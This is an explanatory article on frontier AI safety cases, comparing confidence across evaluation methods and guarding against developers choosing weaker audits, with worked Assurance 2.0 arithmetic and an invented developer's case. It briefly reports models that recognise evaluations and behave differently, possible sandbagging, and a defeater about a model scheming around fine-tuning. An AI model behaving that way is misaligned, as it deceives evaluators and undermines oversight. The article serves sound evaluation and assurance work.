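# Comparing confidence across evaluation methods in AI safety cases, and preventing the choice of weaker audits

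## Safety cases, evaluations and audits: what is being compared

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in nuclear power, aviation, railways and the petrochemical industry, often because a regulator must approve one before a plant may open. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write them too. Much of their evidence comes from evaluations, which are procedures that produce evidence for a claim about a system, such as running a model through a set of hacking exercises or hiring specialists to try to break its safeguards. Evaluation methods differ greatly in what they can catch, so two passing results can justify very different levels of confidence that a model is safe. The developer also usually has a say in which method is used. A reviewer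 therefore needs some way to compare the results, and some protection against a developer who picks the easier evaluation.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Their use spread after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), critics said that fixed design rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe enough. The developer must explain why its evidence makes a bad outcome unlikely, so it is not enough to show that it ran state-of-the-art tests or that its design meets a standard.

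AI companies are still some way from the nuclear model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

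### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the model lacks capability X". Evidence is something a reviewer can observe, such as a test score, a log or a written policy. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Buhl and colleagues add the scope, which is the conditions under which the case holds, such as who has access and which safeguards are running. A case for a model behind a monitored interface does not apply to a copy on a stranger's computer.

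In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through an example for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, which they break up because nobody can test it directly. For novel kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release. For conventional attacks, they list scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and work through one in full, in which a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They replace this scenario with a suite of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system, and set a threshold at the score that a cybersecurity apprentice would reach. A test can then settle the remaining claim that the model did not score above the apprentice's baseline on the suite.

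Each of these steps needs its own support. The scenarios have to include the easiest routes to serious harm, and the exercises have to resemble real attacks closely enough that a model's failure in the exercises predicts failure in a real attack. Testers also have to bring out what the model can really do through better prompts, extra tools or further training on the task, which is called elicitation. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. Goemans and colleagues include several defeaters in the template, such as the possibility that commercial pressure leads evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly.

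Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticise much of this. They point out that the template cites evidence for its claim about novel attacks but gives no argument connecting the two. They also object that AI developers tend to write the safety case at the point of release and base it on having found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design. They warn that this can produce "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps the decision. The missing argument makes evaluations harder to compare, because if a developer has not said how a result supports a claim, a reviewer has no basis for asking whether a different test would have supported it equally well.

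Most AI safety cases use one of a few kinds of argument, which Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out:

- An inability argument: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
- A control argument: the system could not cause the harm given the measures that contain it.
- A trustworthiness argument: the system could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as intended.

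Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for a system, mainly with much more powerful models in mind. The kind of argument determines what testers should do. For an inability argument, they switch off the safeguards and try to elicit the model's strongest performance, while for a control argument they leave the safeguards on and attack them. Buhl and colleagues expected inability arguments to weaken as models gained dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's November account of its own practice does rely heavily on sandboxes and monitoring.

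### Where the evidence comes from

Developers rely most on automated test suites, in which a program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, so the test can be repeated on every new version. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that scores shift with design choices as small as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the model misbehave or to get round its safeguards, and they adapt as they learn. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI and Google as combining automated tests with expert red-teaming, much of it still in-house.

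A human trial, often called an uplift study, measures what people can do with the model's help. Goemans and colleagues value these trials as direct evidence of whether a model lowers the skill an attacker needs. The trials are expensive, and paid volunteers may lack a real attacker's determination. A human trial also cannot simply replace an automated one, because a skilled attacker might build the model into an agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, and that agent might do things that no volunteer using a chat window would manage.

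All of these methods judge a model by its behaviour under test, which is a problem if the model can tell it is being tested. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report describes models that in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and behaved differently. The company also raised the possibility of "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. This is one reason to examine model internals, meaning the computations inside the model and the record of its training. Buhl and colleagues thought in 2024 that safety cases would eventually need such evidence, but noted that even developers did not yet understand their models at that level.

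The last source is a review of company practice. Reviewers read policies, logs and records of decisions, and interview staff. They can find out whether customers will get the same safeguards that testers attacked and who has the authority to switch them off, which nobody can learn from testing the model alone.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

In an audit, an outside party examines a developer's claims, systems and practices, and may carry out several evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. The audits it proposes include both, with deep access to the company's unpublished information.

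They warn against "abstraction errors", where someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model can pass every test while its developer stores it where a thief could copy it, or lets staff use a version without the safeguards. Audits also vary, and Brundage and colleagues grade them by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

An outside evaluator's work on a model is not automatically an audit, and it can be limited even as an evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before public release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ultimately received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, states that an independent evaluation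 often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio deserves credit for publishing the terms, because a reader who saw only the words "independently evaluated" would not know how limited the assessment was.

### A claim, a result and the confidence between them

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a weather forecast to separate the content of a claim from confidence in it. A forecaster predicts that tomorrow will be sunny all day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, a listener may hold 95% confidence in this one. The prediction of sunshine is the content of the claim, and the 95% reflects how reliable the forecasting is. If the example also included a barometer, its reading would be a result, and how much that result supported the forecast would depend on the barometer and on what else the forecaster knew.

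A safety case might claim that a model cannot break into a certain kind of network, and the evaluation result might be that the model solved none of the exercises in a suite. Confidence is how strongly the argument and evidence together justify believing the claim. Ryan quotes Anthropic's statement that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The same score of zero could justify high confidence if the exercises were realistic and the testers spent weeks on elicitation, and low confidence if they tried each problem only once.

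The confusion gets worse when the claim contains a probability. "The safeguards fail in under 1% of attempts" is a claim about the safeguards. Someone's confidence in that claim, which could be high or low, is separate from the 1%. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can trade the strength of the claim against confidence in it, since a weaker claim is often easier to support with high confidence. So a reviewer who compares two methods has to hold the claim fixed. Otherwise, the method that seems to give more confidence may only have supported a weaker claim.

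### An invented case: Larkfield and its model

In this invented example, a developer called Larkfield wants to release a model called Lark to paying customers through a monitored interface. Larkfield must show that Lark poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and its safety case rests on two claims.

The capability claim is that Lark, even with its safeguards off, cannot take a technical non-expert through a complete intrusion into a hardened industrial network. This is a yes-or-no claim, and Larkfield supports it with an inability argument.

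Lark can, however, do lesser things that would help a criminal, such as writing working attack code for publicly known flaws. Larkfield filters requests and answers to block that kind of help, and it makes a rate claim that these safeguards fail in under 1% of serious attempts. An attempt is serious if the person intends to get the help and works to get around the filters, and the safeguards fail if that person gets something usable. This part of the case is a control argument. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many people will try and how much damage each success would do, and testing the filters can't determine either.

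Nobody has told Larkfield which methods to use. It has these to choose from:

| Method | For the capability claim | For the rate claim |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test suite | Run Lark on scored hacking exercises with the safeguards off | Replay a stored collection of known attacks on the filters |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists give Lark tools and extra training and try to bring the capability out | Specialists invent new attacks on the filters |
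| Human trial | Non-experts attempt a realistic intrusion, some with Lark and some without | Recruits try to get forbidden help in whatever way occurs to them |
| Examination of internals | Look for signs that Lark is holding back during tests | Check whether Lark internally registers a disguised request as harmful |
| Review of company practice | Confirm that the tested version is the one for release | Confirm that the filters run for every customer |

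The entries for internals and company practice would normally back up one of the other methods, since neither could establish the claim alone.

Buhl and colleagues consider this freedom to choose methods that suit a particular system a strength of safety cases, because developers know their systems best and a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. But it also means that comparison can fail in two ways.

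Suppose that Larkfield, in good faith, runs the automated suite for the capability claim because that is the method its engineers know, and Lark passes. A month earlier, the same reviewer approved a competitor's model after specialists had spent weeks fine-tuning it and building tools for it without achieving an intrusion. The reviewer's form has one box for the capability claim, and both models get a tick. Lark is therefore released with weaker support for the claim than the form suggests. The reviewer has no test for equal assurance, the requirement that any permitted method justify at least the same confidence in the same claim. Such a test may be hard to devise, because a human trial and an automated suite can each catch failures that the other misses, and then it isn't obvious that either is stronger.

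Suppose instead that Larkfield's engineers have tried Lark informally and know that it does poorly on short exercises but alarmingly well when it has good tools and a few days. Larkfield submits results from the short exercises, and every sentence in its report is true. This is audit shopping, which means choosing an auditor, method or set of terms because it is more likely to give a favourable result. Developers can shop for auditors as well as test suites, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement. They observe that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Audit shopping may not feel like cheating to the people doing it, because a team under deadline can find sincere reasons to prefer the method that lets it ship.

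The honest reviewer misreads the result, and knowing more about what each method can detect would correct that mistake. This knowledge would help less against Larkfield's engineers. Even if the reviewer knew that two methods were equally reliable across models in general, the engineers might still know which one Lark would pass.

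## Setting the claim and the confidence each part needs

Before Larkfield and its reviewer can compare ways of testing Lark, they have to settle what a test must show and how confident they need to be that it has shown it. If they leave either open until the results come in, Larkfield could switch to a weaker claim when the evidence for the original one is weak, or decide that 80% confidence is enough.

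Barrett and colleagues write the relation between claim and confidence as a formula:

P(safe) = f(P(claim), P(conf))

P(safe) is the belief that the deployed system will be safe. P(claim) is the probability of safety that the claim states, and P(conf) is how much confidence the argument justifies in that claim. A claim that the system poses no cyber risk would set P(claim) to 1. A developer who replaces a strong claim with a weaker one lowers P(claim) to raise P(conf).

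Barrett and colleagues don't say what the function f is. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that can fill the gap when someone can put a number on the risk:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

R is the overall risk and P(ok) is the confidence that the argument is correct. R(ok) is the risk if it is correct, and R(not ok) is the risk if it isn't.

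Lark's rate claim illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Suppose the safeguards would fail in 30% of serious attempts if Larkfield's argument for them were wrong. With 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1%, the expected rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. With 99% confidence in a weaker claim of 2%, it is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 2.3%. The weaker claim has the lower expected rate because most of the stronger claim's expected rate comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If the safeguards would fail in only 3% of attempts when the argument is wrong, the stronger claim would have the lower expected rate, at 1.2% against 2.0%.

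A developer who weakens a claim is therefore not always being evasive. But moving from 1% to 2% doubles the number of successful attacks the claim allows. That is a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and Larkfield's testers shouldn't make it while trying to get a pass.

In aviation and car-making, standards specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much assurance is enough. In the invented case, Larkfield and the reviewer agree before any testing that they need 95% confidence that Lark poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This target is modest, and Barrett and colleagues warn that it could fall far short of what a high-risk system needs.

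### Assurance 2.0, step by step

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases, mainly for conventional critical systems such as flight control. Their 2024 paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* describes how an assessor reaches confidence in such a case. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues and expanded the branch about novel attacks. In their example, a hypothetical developer claims that it would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company switches the model off within one more day.

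**Logical soundness.** Each step in the argument should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. For example, activities that take one, five and one days take seven days in total only if each starts as soon as the last one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to write down this kind of condition as a side-claim, so that a reviewer can see and challenge it. A side-claim needs support like any other claim.

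Evidence can't logically prove a claim, so the assessor has to judge whether it is weighty enough to treat the claim as true. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from the useful claim it is meant to support. For example, the measurement might be that Lark solved none of the exercises, while the useful claim is that Lark cannot guide a non-expert through an intrusion. Someone has to justify inferring the claim from the measurement.

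High confidence after a test doesn't mean that the test contributed much, because the assessor may have been confident already. One measure of the contribution, which Bloomfield and Rushby take from Keynes, is

log( P(C | E) / P(C) )

where P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(C | E) is its probability afterwards. An expert who moves from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) scores 0.26 with logarithms to base 10, which they call "rather lukewarm". Another measure, from the codebreaker I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. When the evidence is a pass, the second of these is the false-pass rate, the probability that a method passes a system for which the claim is false.

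Bloomfield and Rushby give an example about software testing, using probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air". Software that passes the tests is 99.5% likely to be correct, but incorrect software would also pass about a third of the time. Under the example's starting assumptions, the software was already about 98.5% likely to be correct, so a pass added only one percentage point. A reviewer who looked only at the 99.5% would greatly overestimate how good the tests are.

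People then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. A defeater can undermine a claim directly, the quality of the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. In Barrett and colleagues' example, some earlier cyberattacks had gone unnoticed for many weeks, which casts doubt on the claim that new ones will be detected within a day. Executives under commercial pressure might also ignore the shutdown procedure. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim above it in the argument count as unsupported. The developer has to refute the defeater, change the system or the argument to address it, or show that what remains is too small to matter.

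Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to take part, because a team that builds a safety case is motivated to find the system safe. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of prosecution and defence partly correct each other. They also cite a missile defence system whose external review found a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved credited the discovery partly to reviewers who had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

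Someone has to decide whether a safety case is acceptable despite its residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby class a doubt as significant if it exceeds the threshold for concern by itself, and the developer must then fix the problem. Smaller doubts can still add up, so ten unresolved warnings from an automated code checker might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

Barrett and colleagues got stuck at this step. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can say in advance what a novel attack will look like. If doubt remains about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, which means assessing attacks that nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing that society could withstand and recover from such an attack, but don't develop the argument.

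The assessor assigns probabilities to the claims at the bottom of the argument only after completing the earlier steps, then uses them to work out the probability of the claim at the top.

### Carrying confidence up the argument

Barrett and colleagues used the two rules that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time. Under the product rule, the assessor multiplies the confidences in a claim's subclaims and side-claim to get the confidence in the claim. Under the sum of doubts, the assessor converts each of those confidences into a doubt (90% confidence is 10% doubt), adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. A result below zero counts as zero.

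Their seven-day fragment has seven components: three claims resting on evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that no time is lost between the activities. They gave illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three claims, 80%, 90% and 70% to the matching side-claims, and 80% to the last side-claim. Multiplying all seven gives about 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the other rule gives a confidence of zero. Under either rule, the conclusion gets little support even though most of the individual confidences are fairly high.

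They then worked backwards from a target of 95%, with the same confidence p in every component. The product rule gives

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

and the sum of doubts gives

7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

Either way, each component needs about 99.3% confidence. If one of them reached only 95%, the other six would have to be completely certain. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% for claims that depend on forecasts, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. A full safety case has many more components, so each would need even higher confidence, about 99.7% if there were twenty.

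The calculation assumes that the argument is sound, that every component is necessary, and that together they are enough. The product rule also assumes that the components are independent, or that each figure is conditional on the other components holding. Independence is often doubtful because several components may depend on the same team and budget.

The sum of doubts works whether or not the components are independent, because the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong can never exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the rule as needing no assumptions about dependence, but Barrett and colleagues mistakenly list independence as an assumption here too. 99.3% is therefore a safe target even when nobody knows how the components affect each other.

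To apply this to Lark, Larkfield and the reviewer split the top claim into seven parts, all of which must hold:

1. Lark cannot take a non-expert through a complete intrusion (the capability claim).
2. The safeguards fail in under 1% of serious attempts (the rate claim).
3. The version that the testers examined is the version that Larkfield releases.
4. The filters run for every customer.
5. Nobody can obtain a copy of Lark and run it without the filters.
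6. A failure rate of 1% is low enough.
7. Lark offers no other route to serious cyber harm.

The target for each of the seven parts is at least 99.3% confidence, so the doubts add up to at most 4.9%, within the 5% allowed. Confidence in the capability claim has to account for everything that could make a pass misleading, including unrealistic exercises and weak elicitation. Otherwise Larkfield could report 99.3% confidence in the test result and leave doubts about the test itself out of the total.

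The split can also be uneven. Engineers can check part 3 almost conclusively by comparing digital fingerprints of the two versions, so some of its share of the doubt could go to part 6, where nobody has good data. But Larkfield and the reviewer need to agree on the split before the results arrive, because a developer who could change it afterwards would always give the most doubt to whichever part had done worst.

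### Where the starting probabilities come from

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the numbers for the lowest-level claims. Engineers often ask experts, and one established way to do this is the Delphi method, in which each panel member gives an estimate, sees a summary of the others' answers and then revises. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to recruit experts, so they built a panel out of language models.

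The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that much stronger models have since overtaken. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a regulatory policy analyst. The researchers set the model's randomness high so that the copies would disagree. The process ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers stayed steady between rounds.

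As a test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All had first appeared after 1 December 2023, later than the model's training data, and had since been settled. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the human forecasters had sometimes had more than six months of extra news. The panel's estimates were also less extreme. Its copies tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, although this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

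Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was true. The panel gave 71% to the defeater that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, 66% to evaluators under pressure biasing their choice of tasks, and 19% to a model scheming to get round fine-tuning. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviation for each defeater was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

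They count this consistency as an advantage over human experts, and it does help reviewers, because a third party can rerun the procedure to check whether the developer reported the result honestly. But ten similar answers show only that the procedure is stable, not that its estimates are accurate. The 50 panellists all came from one model and its training data, so they could share a mistake, and calling one of them an economist doesn't give it independent knowledge. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. That may mean that the seven defeaters are about equally likely, or that the model tends to rate any plausible worry as probable.

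The Metaculus test is of limited help. It covered general events whose outcomes someone could later look up, whereas nobody has settled whether these eight defeaters are true. It was also far too small to check probabilities as high as a safety case needs. If the panel gave 99.3% to each of 100 claims and was perfectly calibrated, it would be wrong less than once on average. One or two errors would not distinguish a true 99.3% from a true 98%. That difference matters because Lark's case would reach only about 87% if each of its seven parts were at 98%. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to do this work for now, perhaps with help from models.

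### Choosing a rule that fits the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. They said so in an August 2025 note added to their earlier paper, and in a December 2025 report they explained why and offered replacements. Under the old rules, every added subclaim lowers the calculated confidence, so a developer could raise it by deleting a whole branch of the argument. This happens whether the subclaims deal with different dangers or address the same danger in different ways, though in the latter case a second subclaim should raise confidence.

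The new method treats a concern as a specific way in which a claim could be false. Confidence in the claim is the share of the total probability left once the remaining concerns are taken away, so each subclaim adds confidence by eliminating some of them. The right formula depends on how the subclaims divide this work. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the options with three subclaims held at 90%, 85% and 80%:

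| Rule | When it fits | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All are needed and nobody knows how they are related | 55% |
| Product | All are needed and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Conditional chain | Each builds on the one before (89% for the second given the first, 95% for the third given both) | 76.1% |
| Simple average | Each covers a separate, equally important share of the concerns | 85% |
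| Weighted average | Each covers a separate share, here 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Highest value | The concerns covered by one include all those covered by the others | 90% |
| Product of doubts | Each addresses the whole claim, and they fail independently | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby reworked Barrett and colleagues' fragment with the new method and concluded that it was a conditional chain, because revising the safety case is useful only after detection, and the shutdown depends on both detection and revision. Barrett and colleagues' figures for the three subclaims were already conditional in this way, so multiplying them was correct. The result is 21.8% before the last side-claim, which brings it back to 17%. The 2025 report changes the answer for many arguments, but an argument with seven parts that must all hold still needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

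Lark's argument needs both the capability claim and the rate claim to be true. If Larkfield had 99% confidence in one and 80% in the other, the probability that both are true could not be higher than 80%. Treating the claims as covering separate hazards and averaging them with equal weights would give 89.5%. Averaging makes sense when only one of the separate cases will arise and nobody knows which. Bloomfield and Rushby require a further category for hazards that occur together, and nearly all the weight for Lark would belong there, since a released model will attract both kinds of attacker.

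The same three starting figures can produce anything from 55% to 99.7% depending on the rule used to combine them, so the choice of rule can matter more than the evidence. Larkfield and the reviewer should agree on the rule when they agree on the claim. For Lark they use the sum of doubts, which requires the least knowledge of how the parts are related.

### The case against numerical confidence

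Many safety engineers distrust attempts to quantify confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could capture what matters in a body of qualitative evidence.

The most thorough criticism comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), who examined twelve proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The proposals usually gave only one worked example with a plausible answer, and ten included no empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the original examples where they could, then altered them to see whether the answers stayed sensible. They found a counterexample for nine of the twelve.

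Bloomfield and Rushby, who disagree with the pessimistic conclusion, describe several of these counterexamples:

- A claim has twenty subclaims, nineteen of them well supported and one very poorly. Most techniques still give high confidence in the claim, because the nineteen outweigh the one.
- A claim has two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the developer divides the first into ten smaller subclaims and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.
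- A safety argument depends on a complete list of hazards. When confidence in the list falls from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

In the last case, the developer has almost certainly overlooked hazards, yet the calculated figure barely changes. Graydon and Holloway worry that decision-makers will trust such a figure because it looks rigorous.

In their 2026 critique, Feakins and colleagues found that the cyber template's branch on novel attacks lacked an argument. Barrett and colleagues had to invent one before they could calculate anything, and they acknowledge that it is not strong. If a developer skipped this work and asked experts for a probability instead, the number would hide the missing argument. A figure of 95% would also make what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety" look more convincing, because its precision would suggest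 an analysis that nobody had done.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using numbers where logic is needed. In Assurance 2.0, the assessor calculates probabilities only after finding the argument sound and resolving the defeaters. The assessor would therefore have stopped at the one very poor subclaim out of twenty, or at the almost certainly incomplete list of hazards, before calculating anything. They also multiply by the confidence in the side-claim, so the hazard example would give 89.9% with a good list and almost zero with a bad one. They consider the example with ten smaller subclaims contrived, because an argument usually divides in a natural way and a tenth of a test campaign would not justify the same 95% as the whole.

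The reply works for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Suppose nineteen subclaims each have 99% confidence and the twentieth has 80%. A reviewer might well accept the twentieth as true, especially late in a long review. The average is 98%, but the probability that all twenty hold is at most 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most of these methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They still recommend the sum of doubts and the product rule as an additional warning, because those rules are sensitive to it. This is sensible, provided someone checks the individual figures as well as the total.

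Putting logic first also makes the calculated confidence hard to interpret. Assurance 2.0 calls an argument sound only when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. If assessors have reached that point, a result of 17%, or even 80%, is odd. Either they accepted the argument too easily or the number doesn't measure what the decision depends on. Bloomfield and Rushby took the second view of their older rules, writing that the absolute values "carry little significance".

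The reply also doesn't provide the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their new method avoids the known counterexamples, but not that systems whose cases scored 95% turned out to be safe more often than systems whose cases scored 80%. For frontier AI, such a study would need a long record of safety cases and their outcomes, and developers have only just begun to write safety cases.

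Confidence stated in words can mislead people, just as numbers can. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. They also mention the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts about the seals in cold weather. In both cases, people read more into an estimate than it supported.

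The 99.3% target for Lark is best used to limit how much doubt each part of the case can add. If a method could never justify more than 90% confidence in the capability claim, the case will fail however good the other six parts are, and the reviewer can see this before Larkfield spends three months on the method. The final 95% total is not a measured probability that Lark is safe.

### Figures from differently structured cases

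Suppose the competitor whose model the reviewer approved a month earlier had also put a figure on its case, dividing its argument into twenty parts and reaching 99.3% confidence in each. Adding up the doubts leaves the competitor with a total of 86%, compared with Larkfield's 95%. The evidence for each part is equally strong in both cases, and the competitor may have been more careful to list what could go wrong. A reviewer who ranked the two cases by their totals would reward Larkfield for listing less.

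Bloomfield and Rushby also allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to correct for this penalty on thoroughness, but Barrett and colleagues note that this makes assessments harder to compare. The totals also differ if one team takes its starting probabilities from cautious engineers and another from a panel of language models.

Reviewers should generally not compare totals from differently structured cases. Bloomfield and Rushby intended the calculation for comparing different arguments about the same system, or different parts of one argument. Even then, the reviewer has to check that a change in the total reflects a change in the evidence. Two developers could make their totals more comparable by agreeing on the same top claim, list of parts, rule and way of eliciting probabilities, but they would then have something close to a shared template.

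Comparing two evaluation methods can avoid most of these difficulties because it involves only one part of the argument. The reviewer holds Lark's other six parts fixed and asks how much confidence in the capability claim the automated suite and expert red-teaming would each justify. Both methods have to reach 99.3% confidence in the same claim.

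## Estimating how much confidence one evaluation supplies

Before the reviewer can ask whether an automated suite and expert red-teaming are equally good, someone has to work out how much confidence a single result from either one justifies. That depends on five questions:

1. What exactly did the evaluator test?
2. How many independent trials did the evaluator run?
3. How likely was the evaluator to notice a failure?
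4. How hard did the evaluator work to bring out the model's abilities?
5. How closely did the test resemble real use?

The first question matters because a result, like a safety case, holds only for a particular set-up. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calls this set-up the "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. Srivastava proposes labelling every piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from and an expiry date, so that changing one component invalidates only the evidence that depends on it. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions, but recording the configuration takes very little effort.

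### What a clean result rules out

The rate claim is the easiest place to start because it is about a frequency. In the invented case, Larkfield replays 300 attacks from its stored collection and finds none that gets usable help past the filters. The safeguards might never fail, or they might fail occasionally and Larkfield was lucky. If they fail in a fraction p of serious attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is

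(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 300 attempts, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean run, which is the false-pass rate, would be at most about 5%. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects, often through a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/n. When a trial reports finding no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The thoroughness of the search matters just as much for Lark.

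### Failures that the evaluator misses

An automated judge (a program, usually another language model, that scores the answers) decides whether each of Lark's answers contains usable help. Suppose it notices only 60% of real failures. The rate of failures that Larkfield would see is then 0.6 × p, and the bound on the true rate is

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / 0.6

With 300 clean trials, this comes to about 1.7%, so Larkfield can no longer claim a failure rate under 1%. To bring the bound back to 1%, it needs about 498 clean trials, the point at which (1 − 0.006)ⁿ falls to 5%.

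*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out failure rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% when detection is perfect. The same formula gives 29 trials for a rate of 10%. The last column repeats the calculation for Larkfield's judge.

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% | Clean trials, perfect detection | Clean trials, 60% detection |
|---|---|---|
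| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,928 |

Halving the detection rate roughly doubles the number of trials needed. If replaying an attack takes almost no resources, running more trials may take fewer resources than building a better judge.

This only works if the judge has the same 60% chance of catching each failure and misses failures independently. Each new trial then gives it another chance to find the problem. A judge that caught every failure in English and none in other languages could also score 60% overall, but repeating the trials would never reveal the failures in other languages.

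Larkfield also has to know the judge's detection rate, the 60%. It can estimate this rate by giving the judge answers that people have already identified as failures. If the judge caught 30 out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 47%, and Larkfield would need about 640 clean trials to allow for that. This calculation combines two 95% bounds, each with 5% doubt, so it guarantees only 90% confidence in the result.

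Judges make the opposite mistake too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a judge by its true positive rate, the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. The failure rate that the judge reports is

reported rate = true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)

If Larkfield's judge wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable answers and the true failure rate were 1%, the measured failure rate would be about 2.6%, mostly from false alarms. Larkfield can filter these out by having a person check every flagged answer, but that won't find the failures the judge missed.

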